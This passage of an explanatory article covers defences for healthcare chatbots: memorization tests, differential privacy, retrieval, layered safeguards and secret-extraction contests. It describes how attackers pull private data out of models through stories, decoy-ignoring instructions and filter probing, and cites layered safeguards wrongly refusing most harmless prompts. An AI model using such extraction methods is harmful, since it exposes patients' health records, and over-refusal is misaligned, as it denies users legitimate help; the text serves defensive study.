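*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests that measure how much an attacker has to know about a patient to obtain sensitive information, and whether the output depends on that patient's record or on general medical knowledge. The researchers tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which, unlike a chatbot, takes a list of codes for a patient's diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results and predicts the codes that come next.

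In the test for sensitive diagnoses, the researchers gave the model either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing any codes for the diagnosis. The model generated many continuations for each patient, and the researchers counted a positive prediction if more than 30% contained the diagnosis.

| Type of diagnosis | Patients who have it | Found from age alone | Found from 50 codes | Correct positive predictions, 50 codes |
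|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0% | 1.8% | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0% | 11.4% | 72% |

Age alone revealed nothing. With 50 codes the model missed most patients, but its positive predictions were right far more often than chance. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack poses very little risk if it requires a dozen laboratory values from someone's record, because the attacker already has access to protected data. This is convincing for a neighbour, but less so for someone who has an innocuous part of a chart and wants to learn the rest, such as an employer with a bill for blood tests.

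A model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised it. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Such counts are common in people with HIV, so a doctor might suspect it too. In another case, the record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency department visit, and 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. Nothing in the record clearly suggested that diagnosis, so the researchers flagged the case for further checks.

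The follow-up check changes personal details, such as age, and leaves everything else the same. If the sensitive prediction disappears after a small change, the model was probably relying on one person's record. In an example close to Helen's, the model correctly predicted hepatitis C, and still did when the researchers entered similar ages. They concluded that it was using a general pattern. But age was the only demographic detail this model used. A model that had memorised a record full of unusual codes might make the same prediction from those codes at any age, so passing the check is limited reassurance.

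Another test tries to determine whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. For a model trained at an HIV clinic, that fact alone would be sensitive. EHRMamba2 gave slightly different scores to patients inside and outside its training data, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when the researchers supplied a long stretch of each record.

These results don't transfer directly to a chatbot trained on notes. EHRMamba2 never processed names or free text, whereas Kang and colleagues deliberately trained their models on both. The MIT tests also didn't use story-based prompts, and the only defence they included was that the data had already been de-identified.

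### Leaving records out

Jun considers leaving sensitive patient data out of training the most fundamental protection. If the model was never trained on Helen's notes, no story can extract them from its weights. An appointment assistant loses almost nothing this way, because moving a booking doesn't require training on real charts. A hospital that wants a model to suggest diagnoses or draft discharge summaries gives up more. Li and colleagues cite studies in which models adapted with medical data outperformed general ones by up to 20% on diagnosis, though some of that training used published literature instead of patient records.

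Patient data has to be excluded from every round of training. Li and colleagues found that models kept up to 87% of what they had memorised from earlier training on medical text after being fine-tuned on new tasks. A vendor can therefore fine-tune on data with no patient records and still sell a model that contains patients' notes from an earlier round. The clinic should ask about the model's whole training history.

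Developers can also train on artificial records, but these have to be generated by a program that learned from real charts. Tahera and colleagues warn that the program may reproduce a real patient's unusual combination of details. Developers would have to test it for memorisation as well.

### Removing names from the notes

De-identifying notes before training takes considerable work. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used pattern rules, several rounds of detection by a language model and manual checks to find the identifiers in a large set of German clinical letters.

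A small error rate can still expose many patients. Suppose a tool finds 97% of names, as dictionary tools did in the nursing notes mentioned earlier, and Helen's name occurs 20 times in her chart. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The developer therefore can't assume that her name is absent from the data, although the model won't necessarily memorise a mention that survives.

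If the tool does remove every mention, the neighbour can't retrieve her diagnosis by giving her name. He would have to describe her well enough for the model to single out her record, and details other than a name can identify a patient. Hospitals reduce this risk by making those details less specific, for instance by shortening postcodes or merging rare diagnoses into broader groups, but the model then learns less about rare diseases.

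Tahera and colleagues also point out that after a hospital has cleaned its data, identifiers can reappear in temporary exports, logs and monitoring screens. A developer who later trains a model on one of those exports or logs would put the identifiers back into the training data.

### Removing duplicates

Doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's and change a few lines. If Helen's chart repeats the sentence about her hepatitis test in fifteen notes, the model trains on that sentence fifteen times in every pass through the data. Removing the copies makes the model less likely to memorise the sentence and reduces the compute needed for training.

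The developer has to decide how similar two notes must be to count as copies. A loose rule could delete a note that differs from the previous one only in the dose, which may be the most important fact in it. A strict rule keeps notes that state the same diagnosis in different words. Removing duplicates also doesn't guarantee protection, since a model can memorise a sentence that occurs only once, especially if training passes over the data several times.

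### Differential privacy

Ideally, a developer would train one model with Helen's real result and another with a different result, then check that users couldn't tell the two models apart. Doing this for every patient would be far too expensive. Differential privacy is a training method that limits in advance how easily users could tell such models apart.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that are identical except for one patient's records, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *R* of possible trained models,

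P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one patient's records can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. It must be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a method that published one randomly chosen patient's whole chart could meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to that fraction.

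The guarantee covers every answer the model gives, because its answers depend on the training data only through the weights. Unlike a filter, it therefore applies whether the prompt is a direct question, an encoded message or a story, and over any number of turns. If δ is negligible and the other patients' records reveal nothing about Helen, the odds the neighbour assigns to her having hepatitis C can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. The table shows how far his estimate can rise if he initially thinks there is a 1% chance she has it.

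| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less. At ε = 0, the model's answers don't depend on Helen's record at all. The rebuilt assistant meets this condition by keeping her entry out of the context. But a model trained with ε = 0 and negligible δ could learn almost nothing from any patient, so developers have to accept some risk to get a useful model. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee alone would hardly protect Helen.

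The usual method, called DP-SGD, changes each step of training. The software works out the adjustment to the weights, *g*ᵢ, that each patient's records call for, and shrinks any adjustment larger than a limit *C*. It then adds them together with random noise in proportion to *C*:

Σ *g*ᵢ min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise.

No single patient's data can change the weights by more than *C*, and the noise hides most of that change. The model still learns patterns that thousands of patients share, but it doesn't learn facts about only a few patients, including useful knowledge about rare diseases. Tahera and colleagues recommend adjusting the method to preserve accuracy on rare diseases, but those patients are also the easiest to identify. Training is also slower because the method computes a separate weight update for each patient.

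Wrong settings can weaken the guarantee without visible sign. If the developer treats each note as a separate person and Helen has 20 notes, the limit for all 20 together is 20ε. The same fact may also be in someone else's chart. If her daughter's notes list "mother, hepatitis C", changing Helen's result means changing two patients' records, and the limit becomes 2ε. Each further round of training on the same notes also adds to the total.

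### Moving records to retrieval

A hospital can instead train the model on general medical text and supply patient records through retrieval, with the access checks described earlier. If Helen's neighbour loses permission to see her bookings, or Helen asks the clinic to correct her chart, the change takes effect at the next message without retraining the model.

The hospital has to build the search system and connect it to its records, and the model does not learn from the charts it reads. The risk also moves to the database. Jun notes that retrieval often relies on vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers so it can be searched by meaning. These are newer than conventional databases and may have more undiscovered security flaws. Users may also be able to infer sensitive facts from a series of answers, and strict access control only partly prevents this.

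Retrieval keeps patient data out of the model's weights only if nobody trains the model on the resulting conversations. When a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a patient's chart, the conversation log may contain the patient's diagnosis. If the vendor later fine-tunes the model on those logs, the diagnosis becomes part of the training data.

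## Combining defences and testing them together

An access check can't remove a diagnosis that the model learned from old conversation logs, and an output filter can easily miss one that a reply only implies. Every defence has gaps like these, so operators combine several, a practice known as defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether one layer catches what another misses.

### One request through the layers

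Goh and colleagues propose a sequence of checks for health systems. The software verifies the user's identity and limits how often they can send requests, then screens each message for known attack patterns. If the model tries to use a tool, a gate checks that the action is within its permitted scope. A clinician or administrator must approve high-impact actions, such as changing a record or making a referral.

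The clinic could add such checks to its rebuilt assistant, mainly to protect against its own mistakes. Suppose a faulty software update restores the old appointment tool, which returns all of the day's appointments and each patient's reason for visiting, and the neighbour then asks the assistant to write a scene set at the reception desk.

| Layer | What it has to go on | Errors it can catch | What happens here |
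|---|---|---|---|
| Login and rate limit | The account and its recent activity | Strangers and floods of messages | Passes, because the account is valid |
| Input classifier | The conversation so far | Messages that look like attacks | Passes, because the scene looks harmless |
| Tool gate | The tool call and the session's purpose | Calls unrelated to booking | Passes, because booking requires a list of appointments |
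| Privacy rule | The whole context, now including Helen Brandt's entry | Requests that the model recognises as breaking the rule | Fails, because the model uses her entry |
| Output filter | The answer, the records in the context and the user's permissions | Facts from another patient's record | Blocks the scene |
| Access log | Every record the tool returned | Faults that staff look for afterwards | Shows that Helen's entry reached the session |

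The output filter stops the scene because, unlike the input classifier, it can compare the text with the records this account is allowed to access. The tool gate misses the fault because it checks the request to the tool, not what the tool returns. Human approval wouldn't help either, because writing a story doesn't change any records.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Goh and colleagues describe their layers as independent, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

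Now suppose the same 5% of prompts, perhaps the quietest stories, get past all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, because it also misses some of the other prompts at random. The combined miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 5%,

which is fifty times higher. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

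*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two layers that each miss 10%, the result is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 actions that safeguards should stop an AI agent from taking, in areas such as databases and access keys. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the patterns and one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

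A layer's score on its own did not reliably show how much it would add to other layers. Extra patterns reduced the pattern set's misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed when actions that a judge had referred to a person were counted as missed instead of caught. A clinic that relies on referrals therefore needs staff who will review them.

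The study involved no health data and no attacker who adapted to the defences. Text patterns are better suited to computer commands than to a scene at a reception desk, and they missed 52.9% of even the agent actions outside the area they covered. For the clinic, it would be better to pair an LLM judge with a check that uses the login and ignores the wording.

Testing each layer separately is not enough to predict how the whole system will behave. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open models. The combined system wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the individual results. More attacks also got through than predicted, wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. Such predictions can fail partly because the layers run in sequence, so a layer that edits a prompt changes what the next one receives.

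### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts quickly raise the risk of a leak, even when the leak rate is low. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is about 63%. The table compares this figure with the two results for three layers.

| Chance of a leak per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent layers) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
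| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% (shared weakness) | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Once a story works, the attacker can reuse it. The neighbour might need dozens of attempts to get Helen's result but only one more for the next patient on the list.

To keep the risk of a leak over 100 attempts at 1%, the clinic would need a leak rate of about 0.01% per attempt. Testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a leak to have good evidence of a rate that low.

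### Two contests to extract a secret

Two public contests tested combined defences against people who could change their approach after each refusal. Both hid a secret in the chatbot's system prompt, and neither used health data.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, analysed an online game in which players try to extract a password. In October and November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The software randomly assigned each player one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications (a general chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot that could discuss only wizards).

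After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages with certain words and answers containing the password. Another used a second copy of the model to check the message and the answer. The third was a long, detailed instruction to protect the password. The final level combined all three.

Depending on the type of chatbot, between 2.9% and 6.4% of players who had beaten every earlier level beat the final one. The paper also reports success in up to 42% of sessions at that level for one combination of model and task. The lower rates may include players who never tried the final level. With GPT-4 as a general chatbot, players who succeeded needed an average of 87 prompts, compared with about five against a short instruction.

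To compare the three defences on the same attacks, the researchers sent players' last prompts to each one. Blocking a prompt when any defence refused it stopped 87% of the attacks, while blocking it only when all three refused stopped just 15%. These figures are based on refusals, and some of the answers that got through may not have contained the password.

The stricter rule also blocked more legitimate messages. The table shows false-positive rates for 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 "borderline" prompts, which the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. One borderline prompt is a request for a story about a guard outside a tavern.

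| Model | Long instruction, ordinary | All defences, ordinary | Long instruction, borderline | All defences, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 2.2% | 11.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 26.3% |

The word filter, which blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", caused much of the increase. The long instruction also shortened the answers it didn't block, which is a less visible problem. With GPT-4, the median answer was about 15% shorter than without a defence.

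The model that checked the chatbot's answers was a weaker defence than Pfister and colleagues had expected. They suggest that it was vulnerable to the same attacks as the chatbot because both were the same model. Requests for stories and poems were among the most successful attacks on the general and wizard chatbots, but too few players reached the final level to show how well the combined defences worked against such requests.

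The other contest took place at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams first built defences to protect a six-character secret, then attacked one another's. A defence could include an instruction, a filter written in ordinary code and a filter that used an LLM. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

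The organisers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking that the chatbots could still answer general questions. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 chats succeeded. About 15% of successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones.

All three winning defence teams put false secrets in the instructions and used code to remove the real secret and altered copies of it from the answers. None relied heavily on an LLM to judge the answers. Attackers got around the false secrets by collecting them and telling the model to ignore them. False secrets would be a poor choice for the clinic, because a made-up diagnosis under Helen's name could hurt her as much as a real one.

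Some attackers also used the filters to check their guesses, because a filter could change an answer that contained the real secret. A record filter that blocks a scene only when the diagnosis is correct has the same weakness.

Debenedetti and colleagues expect other customers' data to be harder to filter than a short string. Both contests required the secret to be in the model's context, so neither tested the clinic's strongest option, keeping Helen's entry out of that context. The organisers' check with general questions is also weak evidence of how the defences would affect patients or the nurse who wants to rehearse a scene. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

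### Designing a test for a health chatbot

A clinic can test its assistant on a copy of the system that contains only invented patients, each with a randomly assigned diagnosis and a canary. With ten equally likely diagnoses, a story with a made-up diagnosis will match the patient's record by chance about 10% of the time. A much higher match rate would suggest that the assistant is copying from the records, even when it paraphrases and leaves out the canary.

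For each invented patient, the testers ask for the diagnosis directly in one session and through a story in another. If the diagnosis leaks only through the story in *b* of the *n* pairs of sessions, and only through the direct request in *c*, the story raises the leak rate by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. With *n* = 500, *b* = 15 and *c* = 5, the increase is two percentage points. The testers can add a third version with a false claim of authority.

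Every version needs the same number of turns. If a tester reworks the story twenty times but asks the direct question once, the result will mix the effect of the story with the effect of persistence. The attackers should know which defences they face and adapt to them. The testers should also hold back some new attacks until the clinic has finished adjusting the system, because otherwise the adjustments may block only the attacks already tried. They should report leaks per conversation as well as per message.

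The test should also include legitimate users. Helen's invented counterpart should be able to read her own result, her daughter to move her bookings, and the nurse to rehearse with a made-up patient. A patient should be able to describe a symptom through a long personal story. Some of these messages should be worded much like the attacks, so that a defence can't pass by blocking every story.

Next, the testers remove one defence at a time and repeat the attacks, letting the attackers adapt to each new arrangement. If the leak rate rises from 1% to 4% without the output filter, the filter was preventing three leaks per 100 attempts. If removing either of two layers alone changes nothing, both may be useless, or both may be blocking the same leaks. Removing both would show which is true.

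Finally, the testers log which records entered the context and what the user received. They need both logs to tell the four possible results apart.

| | Record entered the context | Record did not enter the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer disclosed the secret** | Leak from the record | Lucky guess, memorised data or a route missing from the log |
| **Answer did not disclose it** | Silent access, which a later message might exploit | No sign of exposure |

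*The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing routine for clinical LLMs that includes measuring false-positive rates and retesting as models change. The routine covers clinical decisions and excludes purely administrative systems such as the clinic's assistant. The team was still validating it when they published the paper in June 2025.

### A proposed medical framework

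The closest published design is *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, December 2025), which proposes tests that researchers could run on an ordinary computer. The tests use synthetic patient records containing diagnoses, medications and four identifiers: name, date of birth, medical record number and social security number. The attacks include role-play, false claims of medical authority, conversations that escalate over several turns and attempts to extract patient data.

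The framework meets the requirements for invented records and multiple turns, but it treats role-play and data extraction as separate categories. Its role-play example is a question about dangerous drug combinations, not a request for a patient's record. The paper doesn't specify matching direct and story-based requests, legitimate users, or a log of which records the model accessed.

The scoring could also miss the leak that matters most to Helen, her hepatitis C diagnosis. On the framework's five-point scale, an attack succeeds if it scores 4 or 5, but a refusal that still leaks some problematic content scores 2. A separate measure counts how many of the four identifiers leaked, and a diagnosis isn't one of them. An answer that refused to discuss Helen's chart but mentioned her hepatitis C could therefore count as safe on both measures.

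The paper proposes testing GPT-2 and a smaller version of it. These older models continue text and were not trained to refuse requests, so they can't show how well a modern chatbot's safeguards work. The researchers leave tests of defences, medical models and commercial systems to future work, and the number of test scenarios to a pilot study. The paper reports no results, so it provides no evidence about any defence.

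### Limiting the damage

Rate limits reduce how many attempts an attacker can make. Goh and colleagues recommend them mainly to stop users from overloading a system, and suggest a limit per IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A limit per account would work better for the clinic, because patients on its wifi may share one address and the neighbour can get a new one by switching from home broadband to mobile data.

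A daily message limit slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop them. If each message has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak and the clinic allows 20 messages a day, the risk of at least one leak is about 2% after one day but 45% after thirty. A limit also doesn't prevent a leak if the attacker's story works on the first try.

The clinic could instead end a session after a set number of flagged messages. In the Gandalf study, a limit of three stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence, because the defences had already flagged the players' earlier attempts. The number of legitimate sessions this would end depends on the false-positive rate. If the defences wrongly flag 1.9% of messages independently, they will end fewer than one in a thousand legitimate ten-message sessions. At 26.3%, the rate for GPT-4 on borderline prompts, they will end about half. False alarms also tend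 to cluster, since a nurse whose first role-play message triggers the filter will probably trigger it again.

Monitoring can detect problems that checks on single messages miss. Goh and colleagues recommend alerts for unusual use of computing resources, but the neighbour's short stories would use very little. Counting how often an account asks about other people would be more useful, although most alerts will be false because attacks are rare.

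Adding an invented patient to the live appointment system provides a more precise alarm. No user has a legitimate reason to retrieve this patient's entry, so the software can alert staff whenever it reaches a session. This alarm would have revealed the faulty update as soon as the assistant loaded the full list, before anyone asked for a story, but it would not detect an outdated permission that exposed only Helen's record.

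When an alarm is real, the clinic should suspend the affected tool or account and preserve the logs before they expire. Staff can then work out which records reached which sessions, correct the fault and inform patients where the law requires it. They should add the successful attack to the test set and rerun all the tests before restoring the tool, since a repair to one layer can change how the others behave.

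Incident response can prevent further disclosures, but it can't undo one that has already happened, because Helen can't change her diagnosis the way the operators of a password game can change a leaked password. The investigation also depends on which records the clinic kept. An access log can show that her entry reached her neighbour's session, but without a copy of the chatbot's answer, staff may not be able to tell whether he read it. Keeping every answer would solve that problem but give the clinic another collection of health data to protect.
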